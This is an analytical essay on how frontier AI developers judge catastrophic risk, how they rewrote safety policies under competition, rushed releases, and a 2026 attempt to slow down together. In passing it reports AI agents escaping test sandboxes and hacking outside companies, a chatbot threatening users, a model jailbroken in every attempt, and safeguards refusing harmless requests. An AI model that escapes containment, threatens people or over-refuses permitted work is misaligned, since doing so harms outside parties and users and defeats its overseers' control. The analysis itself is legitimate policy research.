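The data only weakly support the idea that learning about AI safety makes people more worried about risk. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in an AI safety fellowship, and their answers alone could produce some of the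 correlation. Field also asked each participant to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and opinions barely changed. A short text is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the result doesn't support the idea that it does.

More recent respondents seem more willing to slow down. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Field's earlier survey asked different people a different question, so we can't compare the two to measure how much opinion has changed. Researchers who support a general slowdown also may not want their own employer to slow down alone.

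### What company staff believe

There is very little survey evidence on the staff of frontier developers, so we have to rely mostly on impressions. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed surveying these staff on whether they would publicly sign a conditional pledge to stop work.

In early 2026, Axios reported that most people at the AI companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology without damaging society or destroying many jobs. In September, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the people with the most power to slow down tend to be the most concerned. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned that month, thought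 OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were racing anyway.

These accounts come from people who chose to speak up, and Marks and Coxon may know their own circles better than they know whole companies. The July statement asking for tools to slow AI development also reflects only the views of people who chose to sign. It had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google on 28 July, according to *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). An employee who did not sign might have disagreed, feared for their job or never seen the statement.

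### High estimates from the people building it

Several senior people in AI have given numerical estimates of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of them, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports another from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own figure "ridiculously high".

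| Who | What might happen | Chance given |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |

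These figures cover different events and periods, so it would be wrong to average them. Others have given warnings without numbers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

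Every estimate in the table is higher than the 5 percent that the median researcher gave in 2023, except the bottom of Legg's range, which equals it. The developers who speak publicly about extinction are therefore not obviously more complacent than their field. Legg's range is also too wide to look overprecise.

A developer who estimates a 10 percent risk that AI will kill everyone may still be overconfident, because the true risk may be 50 percent. But such developers can't be racing because they see no danger, so something else must explain why they carry on. Ten percent is already far above what most people would accept from any other technology, so raising the estimate further might not change what these developers do.

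### Better us than them

Coxon says Anthropic keeps building because its staff expect no rival to act as responsibly as they will. Marks likewise says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Developers can hold an honest view of the danger and still overestimate how responsible they are compared with their rivals, a bias called overplacement.

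Suppose a company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it builds superintelligence first and 20 percent if its rival does. If the company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it joins and has a 30 percent chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 percent. Joining therefore seems to reduce the risk, even though the company believes its own project could kill everyone.

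If the company is no safer than its rival, that benefit disappears. It can also disappear when the company is right to think itself safer, because a new competitor may make both hurry. If joining raises each company's risk by a fifth, to 12 and 24 percent, the total risk is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 24 = 20.4 percent, slightly worse than if the company had stayed out. A founder who overlooks the effect on the rival could make this mistake without overrating the company's safety.

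One company may really be more careful than the others, so this evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic, or any other developer, overrates itself relative to its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's grades are one possible outside ranking, but they measure practices, and a company with better practices could still build the system that fails.

### Why founders say they joined

Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave a different reason in June 2025. He said he had been dragging his feet until he realised AI was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, but said that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. If a disaster is equally likely with or without him, the danger doesn't affect his decision, as in the "cancellation effect" in the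 race models, so he doesn't need to think his company is safer than others.

Musk's remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The supplement also describes an argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page was content to let the best of many kinds of intelligence win, and accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. A founder with that view would take less care to protect humanity than Musk would like, but better calibration would not settle their disagreement because it is about values.

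Yudkowsky and Soares accept that incentives explain some of the race, since an engineer who thinks someone else will build a lethal system anyway may decide to take the salary. But they think psychology matters more, starting with a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even the low end of Amodei's estimate, 10 percent, is 10,000 times that. When giving the estimate, Amodei pointed out that it meant a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine.

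An AI company that judges its safety against its rivals' could accept far too much risk, even if it is right that it is the safest of them. Anaesthetists made the same kind of mistake. For more than two decades, their patients died at over a hundred times the later rate. The doctors knew the figures, but the rate looked low compared with the risks of surgery.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that founders underestimate how hard the problem is, as people often do with their first large project, and that some do not feel the danger they describe. Optimists were more likely to found companies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that OpenAI's founders did not talk about beating China when they started, so they doubt that China is the real motive of people who cite it now.

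Yudkowsky and Soares present much of this as guesswork. Their explanation would be hard to disprove, because they can call a founder deluded for denying the danger or numb for admitting it. The argument about China is also weaker than it seems, since a company can gain a new reason to continue when the competition changes. The claim that founders are too optimistic depends on the true risk being well above the founders' estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that it is, but many of the surveyed researchers would disagree.

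Companies could make their reasons for building AGI easier to test by saying what would lead them to stop. The essay *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* lists reasons that might justify a company worried about AI risk in continuing, such as fear of a less careful rival or of China, or the need to study powerful models to make later ones safe. It calls for each company to name the facts that would remove its reason. If a company said it was racing only because of a particular rival, but continued after that rival stopped, we would know the reason was false or incomplete.

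A reader objected that a company that admitted such dangers might lose business to one that dismissed them. Another replied that Anthropic did not seem to have lost much business over Amodei's 25 percent figure.

### How good are forecasts about AI?

Researchers can check forecasts of AI's progress against outcomes, which they can't do with estimates of extinction risk. In late 2024, the AI security researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, he asked for a range that the reader was 90 percent sure would contain the answer.

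Carlini could see that readers' ranges were too narrow before he knew any of the answers. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Anyone who was unsure could have answered "between 0 and 100 percent". Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought AI was a fad.

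Some of Carlini's readers were 90 percent sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But Carlini's readers were not a sample of developers, and they had nothing to lose by answering carelessly.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that a Google system did it in July 2025.

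The leaders of AI companies have usually expected faster progress than other experts. In January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. In late 2024, Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. The institute's later panel of experts was more sceptical. Its members were asked to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality, and their average answer was 23 percent. Gizmodo wrongly reported this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would happen. An expert who was certain that progress would fall slightly short of the scenario might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it.

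Since then, some forecasters have moved their dates closer to the companies'. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that everyone who wrote its latest forecast now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasters now think their earlier dates were too late, but their new dates have yet to be tested. Musk's date has passed without his forecast coming true.

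Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI's progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised in both directions, so repeated surprises in one direction mean that her updates were too small.

None of these results measures how well developers judge safety. A company could predict its next model's abilities perfectly and still trust its safeguards too much. Forecasting errors can add to that risk by leaving safety work unfinished when it is needed. If a company expects a dangerous ability in 2029 and it arrives in 2027, safety work due in 2029 will be two years late, even if the company never overrated its quality.

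### Tests of confidence in safeguards

The best test of calibration would compare what a company said about its safeguards before a release with what happened afterwards, over many releases. The available evidence is only a few assurances and a few incidents, and the companies gave no probabilities that could be scored.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR, an independent evaluator, examined this argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer measure its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

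Those 16 people probably knew the model better than any outsider, but they were judging their employer's product and, as colleagues, probably shared many blind spots. METR's finding shows that the support for Anthropic's conclusion was weak, not that the conclusion was wrong. It also concerned what the model could do and didn't address whether safeguards would hold if the model could do more.

The incidents of 2026 are closer to a test of safeguards. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marks wrote that models "from multiple developers" had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. The developers presumably would not have run those tests if they had expected this, so they seem to have overestimated at least some of their safeguards.

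These escapes do not show that the developers were overconfident in general, because outsiders do not know how many tests ended without an escape or how likely the companies thought an escape was.

Safety staff often express little confidence about future systems. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want) and is not clearly on track to get one. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

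Executives are more hopeful. Nolan reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, but the consequences can be worse when they don't. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much harm each time, the total harm rises by half.

Both companies also hope that more powerful AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in September 2026, while calling for binding rules to slow the industry down. If developers are overconfident about safety, they are likely to be overconfident about this approach, because they can't fully test it until they have built the systems they are worried about.

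## How companies have set safety rules and released models under competition

Executives who think AI might cause a catastrophe have to decide when each model is safe enough to train or release. Since 2023, most large developers have published rules for making these decisions. They wrote the rules in advance, partly so that commercial pressure would have less influence when they had to decide. When a company changes a rule, it leaves a dated record of what it will no longer promise, and it usually explains why.

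### Two early promises

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

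A lagging developer that sincerely made this promise would have an enmity of zero in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the leader could take every precaution without fear of losing to it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help. Suppose two companies each rate their own safety at 8 out of 10 and the other's at 5, and would assist only projects they rated at 7 or higher. This overplacement would let both make the promise honestly without ever having to keep it, so the race could continue.

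Anthropic's promise was easier for outsiders to check. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities grew faster than its safeguards improved. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing both development and deployment in that case. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could rewrite the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

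### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic released a new version of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The policy lists precautions that the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its test results had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The second reason was that American politics had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the strictest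 requirements alone. A RAND report had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Even a company with no competitors would face the same ambiguous tests and the same state hackers. The difficulty of building the required safeguards does not explain why a company should now be free to continue without them, since the old policy required it to stop in that case. Anthropic justified this change by pointing to rivalry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

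Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up a firm promise because of this forecast about its rivals. Keeping the promise might have let a worse developer take the lead if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is wrong, Anthropic has given its rivals a reason to expect less restraint from it, and they may show less themselves.

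In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. In fact, even if nobody else has released anything dangerous, Anthropic has not promised to delay unless it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful.

### What the competitor clauses allow

Ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on rivals' conduct. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune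 (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

The last of these conditions is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's filters stop 95 in 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50, OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 60 and still be more protective than its rival. Only its judgement of the overall risk would prevent this, and that judgement is difficult to make well from inside one company. Suppose a rival's unguarded model already leads to 40 successful attacks a year, and a second unguarded model would add 2, because most attackers can already use the first. One company might reasonably call 2 extra attacks insignificant, but if ten companies reasoned this way and each released an unguarded model, there would be 20 extra attacks a year, a 50% increase.

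Google DeepMind and Meta also took rivals into account in the safety frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, a condition that a model no longer meets once a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

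Anthropic's clauses work differently from OpenAI's. They form an appendix to its policy, and the main ones cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. The next table compares how the two companies would treat such a model. Its first two rows assume that Anthropic is not clearly ahead.

| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
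| Nobody knows how careful rivals are | Keeps its requirements | Makes no promise to delay |
| A rival releases a high-risk system with weak safeguards | May loosen its requirements, under four conditions | Makes no promise to delay |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Keeps its requirements | Will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| The company is clearly ahead | Keeps its requirements | Will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |

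OpenAI starts from a fixed standard and may lower it if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic promises to delay only if its rivals behave well or fall far behind. The difference matters most when the companies have little evidence of what their rivals are doing, which is usually the case because they keep their work secret. Without that evidence, OpenAI's standard stays in place, while Anthropic is free to continue.

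Anthropic's condition about rivals is also hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, so a single secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all four will do so is only 41 percent.

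Anthropic's promise applies only while it has a clear lead, so it ends when a rival catches up, even though the rival's progress would not make Anthropic's model any safer. The race models predict this, because in them a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix did not require it. In April 2026 it changed the policy to state more clearly that it was free to pause whenever it thought it should. That freedom is compatible with caution, but rivals can rely on it much less than on a promise to pause.

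### Crossing the threshold

These clauses became more important in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold for automated research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. In a report published the day before, it had tentatively concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

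One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026. Since July, it has not counted AI research tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

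A company that redefines a limit it is close to reaching invites suspicion that it is trying to avoid the limit. Anthropic said it made the change because the idea had proved difficult to define. Its later conduct supports this explanation, because it declared the revised threshold met only four months after the July change, when it could have kept saying that the evidence was unclear.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. When experts are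 this divided over a measurement, a company can choose the more convenient answer without being dishonest or even unusually overconfident.

Anthropic told investors that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. Under the policy, it plans to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, whatever its rivals do. The competitor clauses determine whether it also has to delay a model, and they depend on evidence about its rivals that outsiders cannot see.

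### Rushed releases

Model releases show how companies act in practice, beyond what they promise in written rules. The first well-known case was the chatbot Microsoft put in its search engine, Bing, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, reports that Microsoft described its pace as "frantic". In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions on 17 February 2023, ten days after the launch.

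Microsoft said that long conversations confused the system and that it could improve such a new product only by letting people use it. This is partly convincing, since testers rarely foresee everything that millions of users will try. But limiting the length of conversations took little time, so Microsoft could have launched with a limit and relaxed it later.

Microsoft's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training that model in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it as GPT-4 in March 2023. The two partners treated the same model very differently in the same race. Microsoft had more to gain from surprising Google, whose main business is search, so it may have felt more competitive pressure than OpenAI did. Still, OpenAI's delay shows that six months of testing was possible in a fast-moving market.

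The Decoder notes reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, reported that some testers had less than a week to examine the o3 model, and that staff blamed competition for the shorter reviews. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing.

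OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, including by automating some of it. The framework it published a few days later also relied on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, alongside deeper reviews. A program that asks a model 10,000 questions overnight may replace a month of human work. Automation is less useful for finding a danger that nobody has thought to test for, which is the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described. The reports therefore give good reason to think that testers had less time to explore, but they do not show how much risk this added.

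Companies have also released models before publishing the evidence that they were safe.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later | None given at the launch |

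Google said that it had tested Gemini before release. Writing up results takes time, so a late report does not mean that the tests were late, and a company might reasonably publish a shorter report for a small update. But customers were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was labelled "experimental", and the label did not change what the model could do. Without a report, outside experts could not point out a missing test in time to affect the launch.

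#### How much testing time has competition removed?

These cases do not support the circulating claim that competition has cut the time spent on safety evaluation by 40 to 60 percent. If OpenAI's testing time fell from six months to one week, as reported, that would be a cut of about 96 percent, and it would reflect automation as well as competition. Testing also changed in different ways at different companies, so a single percentage does not describe them all.

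The frequency of a company's safety evaluations can be a misleading measure of its caution. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted more time to find out what the model could do. It then extended the interval to six months so that they would not have to rush. This meant fewer evaluations per year but more time for each, so the change could count as either less or more cautious depending on the measure. Neither measure would account for another problem Anthropic admitted, that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

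To estimate how much testing time competition has cut, a researcher would need dated testing records from several companies for comparable models, and a way to account for improvements in testing tools. There is no good reason to rely on the 40 to 60 percent figure unless the people who repeat it can say which releases it covers and who measured the testing times.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

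Some releases have been more cautious. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Withholding Mythos from general release was caution in the sense used here, because Anthropic gave up sales and publicity while rivals were competing for the same customers. The danger was also at least partly real. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was less clear.

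Anthropic may also have had less flattering reasons for the decision. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and the chosen organisations included potential customers for later versions. A company may also lack the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic could still have been sincerely concerned about hacking, and the restriction reduced the danger whatever the motive. But these other possible reasons make it harder to say how much Anthropic sacrificed.

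The restriction was also temporary. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It has kept this arrangement since. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow more help with biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same division.

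Safeguards of this kind have a commercial cost. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests, and more than its less capable Opus 5 model did. A programmer whose requests are repeatedly refused may switch to a competitor. Anthropic accepted that cost to keep a wider margin of safety. It was clearly also trying to reduce the cost, as it had lowered the number of wrongly blocked requests since Fable 5.

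Selling two versions of a model also reduces the sales a company loses by being cautious. If one customer in a hundred needs help with dangerous subjects, the company can check that customer's identity, provide the help, and still refuse it to everyone else. This works much better against misuse than against loss of control, because a model that might escape or sabotage its developer could do so while working for a vetted customer, or inside the company before any release.

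In the same report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but released the model anyway. The company's willingness to revise its view when the facts went against it is evidence against extreme overprecision, but it doesn't show that a more worrying assessment would have stopped the release.

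### Do rivals copy good practices?

Dario Amodei has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which its rivals adopt better safety practices to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes one way this works. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

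This mechanism could work even if customers cared nothing about safety, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. If three candidates, each worth $10 million a year to a company, turn it down because it lacks a safety practice that costs $5 million, the company would gain by adopting the practice. But losing those candidates would not justify a precaution that cost the company $1 billion in lost sales. Amodei is also the main source for the claim, which makes his own company's strategy look good.

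There is better evidence that rivals copied the idea of a safety framework. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted one. Some companies have also introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic switched on in May 2025.

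Competition is only one possible reason for this copying. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments got 16 companies to promise to publish safety frameworks, and several of the later frameworks followed from those promises. A framework also costs little to publish and may persuade lawmakers that stricter rules are unnecessary. The filters are stronger evidence because they cost money to run and sometimes annoy customers.

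Competitor clauses have spread through the same documents. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had them by April 2025, and Anthropic moved its firmest promise into an appendix about competitors in February 2026. No one has shown that the companies copied the clauses from one another. Even so, a company that looks to its rivals for an acceptable standard may weaken its rules when they do, as well as strengthen them.

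Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges a conflict in his strategy, since being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He compares the risk from AI with Anthropic to the risk without it, which nobody can observe. If Anthropic's example lowered the risk from each rival by a tenth, but its progress made dangerous systems arrive a year earlier, the net effect would depend on what safety researchers could have done with that year.

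Rivals have also cooperated directly. Felstead mentions a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and an agreement that year to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders know little about how the agreement works. The testing exercise is more informative because each company gave a competitor the chance to find and publicise faults in its models.

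### Do markets, courts and regulators reward caution?

Askell and colleagues credited three forces with keeping drug companies careful, and the same forces could give AI companies selfish reasons for caution. Customers prefer products that work and avoid companies with a bad reputation. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Regulators can fine a company or keep an unsafe product off the market. In 2019, Askell and colleagues doubted that these forces were yet strong enough to keep AI companies careful.

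The record since then supports both the argument and the doubt. Customers have punished failures they could see. Microsoft restricted its chatbot within days because its odd behaviour was public and embarrassing. Customers have been much less sensitive to missing safeguards, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet loses nothing if the model would also help a criminal. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, researchers cited by Ethics Unwrapped got it to assist with harmful behaviour in every attempt. R1 still alarmed American technology investors, who feared that a cheap and capable rival had arrived.

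There is one sign that investors might reward caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's safety and protect it from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. If investors had expected the delay to put Anthropic behind its competitors, the price should have fallen.

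One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. The company had gone public only that month, and rumours had spread over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have bought because of the rumours, or because they took the delay to mean that the next model would be powerful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that slowing down put it at a competitive disadvantage, as did OpenAI, which had paused some training earlier in the year. A useful test would compare share prices after many such delays with those of similar companies on the same days.

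Courts can encourage caution when a victim can point to a specific product and harm. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, since politicians and journalists were also pressing the company. But courts seem unlikely to exert the same pressure over a disaster that has not yet happened.

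Antitrust law can also discourage caution. If rival companies agree to delay their models, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of supply. Felstead argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies from working together on safety, even if the fear is exaggerated. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government to clarify what was allowed. Until that year, the government had acknowledged in official guidelines that consumers can benefit when competitors collaborate. Clear guidance would remove this obstacle and prevent companies from exaggerating it to excuse their lack of cooperation, as they might now.

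Regulators have mostly turned existing practice into law. California, New York and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as many already did. This prevents a newcomer from gaining an advantage by publishing nothing. It also lets a company that supports such rules spread its practices to rivals that would not otherwise have adopted them.

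But a company required to publish a framework still decides most of what goes into it. Anthropic says it introduced its May 2025 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs", and it has kept them. It withdrew its promise to pause for safeguards that it might be unable to afford or build. Companies facing competition seem to have kept the precautions they could afford, and none of the new laws required the expensive ones. California's law took effect in January 2026 and did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise the following month.

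## The 2026 attempt by rival companies to slow down together

In 2026, the heads of several competing AI companies said publicly that they would like to go slower if their rivals did too. We can compare what they did next with what the theories predict.

The first of these statements came in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, when Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor also paused. A player in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too, because the statement doesn't commit it to anything and it benefits if its rivals are persuaded to slow down.

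According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei believed in January that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. Developers who are sure others won't stop will act as if they would never stop themselves, even if they would stop if everyone else did.

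### A break-in and a pause

Anthropic had changed its position by the summer. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. Six days later, Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous releases.

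In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and another company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August, OpenAI again paused some work because of the hacking skills of its forthcoming Astra model.

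OpenAI stopped both times without waiting for its rivals, so a company can stop despite competition. But the July pause is weak evidence that a company will make sacrifices for other people's safety. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and even a selfish company with no competitors would want to know why before training more.

Overconfidence may have contributed to the break-in. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. The executives may have trusted their safeguards too much, or they may have taken the warnings seriously but decided that the downsides of delay were too great. To tell which, we would need to know how likely they thought such an incident was at the time.

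### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI automates its own development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they were turning to the government because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

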